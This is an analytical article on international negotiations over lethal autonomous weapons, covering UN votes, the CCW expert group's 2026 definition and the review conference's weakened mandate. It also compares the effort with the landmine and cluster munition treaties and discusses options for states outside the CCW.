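
The most informative change in the voting is that the United States joined the opponents of the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In 2023 the five opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, while China, Israel and Turkey were among those abstaining, according to Computer Weekly. Losing the US vote barely changed the totals, but the United States has the largest military budget of any country. In 2025 it also voted against a separate resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. The US delegation objected that this resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The text on autonomous weapons was still modest in 2025, so the change was mainly in US policy.

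### What did the experts agree in September 2026?

The substantive negotiations took place in Geneva, where the expert group met formally for 30 days over three years under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. It finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date was still 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".

At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch called the result "monumental", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group had at least agreed on a definition of the weapons under discussion. On the last evening, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, not on the purpose it was designed for. A manufacturer therefore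 can't avoid the definition by calling an autonomous attack mode a secondary feature.

The definition excludes a weapon used against a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. The chair's example was a particular formation that they had identified. If an officer sees a column of tanks and sends a drone to attack that column, the exception may apply even if the drone picks which tank to hit. The drone counts as autonomous if the officer instead sends it to find and attack any tanks. This distinction is sensible, but outsiders will find it hard to check because the same drone could do both.

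The group also agreed that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with international law, and included restrictions on weapons that can't comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text near the end. They secured several cuts:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
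- the application of international law as a whole, leaving only the laws of war
- the mention of ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The first of these cuts may be the most damaging to the Campaign's aims, which in 2013 included a ban on development. Rules that cover only use would let a government build thousands of autonomous weapons and promise to use them lawfully. The second cut could matter outside wars, where human rights law is the main limit on what police and border guards may do.

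Human Rights Watch still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations. Austria, which has led the push for a treaty, said the outcome was well below its expectations and complained of last-minute changes, but it also wanted to use the text to start negotiations.

Other governments agreed to the text because they thought it would not lead to a treaty. Turkey said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. It also said that "control and human judgment" should not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia welcomed the report, then told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

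### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said delegates therefore spent the whole week in informal talks and never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Rauf, whose account is reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), also put some blame on the EU, saying many delegations see it as a disruptive and hypocritical participant.

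Early in the week, a clear majority of states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
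| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had helped weaken earlier drafts, but Russia made the last objections. Løvold, who wants a treaty, blames both countries. Farge, reporting for Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but says Russia's opposition weakened the final outcome.

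The treaty's supporters had already made their biggest concession before Russia's last objections. By 2 a.m. the text no longer said that the instrument would be binding, though this change got less attention than the word "negotiate". If Russia had accepted that version, states would have had a mandate to negotiate, but the result might have been a political declaration.

"Elaborate" is also less of a defeat than it sounds. In 2019, in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that committee was set up to write a convention, while the CCW states have agreed to write an "instrument" and must do so by consensus.

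### Was this progress?

Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, presented the outcome as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Delegates would work out which weapons states could ban and which they should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

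Campaigners were much less impressed. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the 2018 pledge, called the mandate an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

The new mandate goes further than the one it replaces. In 2023 states told the expert group only to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, according to the mandate quoted in United Nations (2025). They have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. That change explains why somebody proposed "consider and formulate" on the Thursday of the conference, since accepting those words would have restored the verbs of the old mandate.

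Like the old mandate, the new one doesn't settle whether the result will be binding, and it still gives every government a veto. Russia can attend the talks for two years, object to anything binding, and then either accept a declaration or block any outcome. The agreement gives opponents no new reason to compromise, but Tegmark exaggerates slightly in calling it "empty", because it does give supporters a deadline and a text to work on.

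The secretary-general wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In March, In den Bosch said that states would realistically miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

### Why couldn't the majority win?

The immediate reason is the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had exploited it. The previous review conference, in December 2021, failed in much the same way. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of holding the majority "hostage".

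Governments can also use procedure to avoid discussing a subject. Varella describes how states at earlier CCW meetings refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept observers out or insisted on informal sessions. The annual meeting in November 2025 was scheduled for three days but lasted 31 minutes. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 conference, and Varella thinks it was hard to find anyone willing to do the job. Russia's objection over the EU's speaking rights fits this older pattern, though it may also have been sincere.

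The main problem is that Russia and the United States want autonomous weapons, or at least want to keep the option, which is why they use the veto. Russia told the preparatory meeting that these weapons had big advantages and could make it easier to comply with the laws of war. Jamming in Ukraine has strengthened this military interest. If the CCW voted by majority, supporters could probably have adopted a mandate for a binding protocol in November, but Russia and the United States would still have been free not to join it.

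Arguments over definitions took up many of the group's 30 days. Some of this was unavoidable, because autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to an ordinary drone with a software update. But a government that doesn't want rules can also stall by disputing definitions. That excuse is weaker now that the group has agreed on one. Russia was no readier to negotiate in November than before, which suggests that the lack of a definition wasn't what had been holding it back.

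### Did the Campaign copy the wrong model?

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) that the Campaign was unlikely to get the treaty it wanted. They thought it had copied the strategy of earlier disarmament campaigns without adapting it to autonomous weapons. They compared the Campaign with those against blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions.

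| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 | None |
| Where states negotiated | Inside the CCW | Outside the CCW | Outside the CCW | Inside the CCW so far |
| Known victims at the time | Hardly any | Many thousands | Many thousands | Hard to prove |
| Can an inspector recognise the weapon? | Usually | Yes | Yes | Often not, if the autonomy is in the software |
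| Did the United States, Russia and China join? | Yes | No | No | – |

The landmine campaigners had advantages that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots never had. They could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg to a mine. In 2013 nobody could point to a victim of a killer robot, and even in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm whether anyone had used such weapons, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*. Armies had also used mines for decades, so officers could judge what they would lose by giving them up, and many decided they could manage without them. The Campaign was asking armies to give up weapons that they expected to be very valuable, though they did not yet know how valuable.

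The International Committee of the Red Cross cites the ban on blinding lasers as an encouraging precedent because states prohibited them before their use became widespread. The ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance even under the consensus rule. But the treaty covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they use for finding ranges and guiding bombs, so the great powers gave up very little. A comparable treaty today might ban only autonomous weapons that nobody can control, which few generals want.

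Rosert and Sauer's prediction has held up so far, though it is less certain that the Campaign's strategy was the reason. A campaign designed specifically for autonomous weapons would still have needed Russia's agreement in Geneva, and a different slogan seems unlikely to have secured it. The Campaign has also adapted since 2013, moving from a total ban to the two-tier approach and putting human control at the centre of its demands. Their criticism seems strongest on the Campaign's choice of what to oppose. The name "killer robots" made the subject famous, but it encouraged people to picture a distinct kind of machine, when governments were arguing about how much of an ordinary weapon's work software should do.

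The name may also have drawn attention away from targeting support, where armed forces were adopting AI fastest. Stop Killer Robots did mention AI "in the targeting cycle" in its response to the November outcome, but a treaty based on the September definition would not cover the Maven Smart System.

### Should supporters leave the CCW?

After the talks failed in 2021, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International UK called on committed states to start an "external process" like those on landmines and cluster munitions. Five years later, nobody has started one. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere.

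Willing governments negotiated treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions in less than two years each, while the CCW has spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons. Canada invited states to negotiate a landmine ban in October 1996, after the CCW had produced only weak restrictions, and 122 countries signed the treaty 14 months later. Norway began the cluster munitions talks, known as the Oslo Process, in February 2007, and countries signed that treaty in December 2008.

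An outside treaty could also bind some countries with substantial arms industries, since France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden were all among the 42 states in 2025. If they joined, their companies would have to follow its rules even for weapons they wanted to export. The treaty might also embarrass countries that stayed out, as Yoshua Bengio thinks happened with American landmine manufacturers.

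The main argument against leaving the CCW is that the countries with the most advanced programmes would ignore a treaty negotiated elsewhere. The United States, Russia, Israel and India would almost certainly stay out, and China might too. Britain, which has its own arms industry, said in September that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the work. It would also be difficult to shame the countries that stayed out, because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose its target.

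The landmine treaty has become a less encouraging example. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack, which shows that even a well-established ban can lose members when a war comes close. But Finland also signed the 42-state statement in the year it decided to leave the landmine treaty, so a government can evidently want both mines on its border and rules for autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Finland would accept rules that Russia had rejected.

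Supporters have two options between staying and leaving. The General Assembly could order negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Or supporters could use Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments before the conference that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. Under Article 8, a majority of the CCW's parties can have a conference called to consider a new protocol.

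Calling a conference takes a majority of the 128 parties, which is 65, and by September 70 had said they supported negotiations. Supporters had enough votes on paper, but some of the 70 might not want a confrontation with the United States or Russia, and losing six would end the majority. The conference might also end in the same stalemate, because the objectors could attend and would insist on adopting any protocol by consensus. But unlike under the current mandate, delegates would be there to discuss a protocol, and Russia could not strike out the word "protocol" before they began.

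Rauf expects supporters to wait and see what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce before deciding whether to leave. Governments that want to keep Britain, France and Germany involved have good reason to try the CCW again. But the delay could hurt their chances of getting a treaty, because by the end of 2028 more armies will own autonomous weapons, and more of the treaty's current supporters may have decided they need them.
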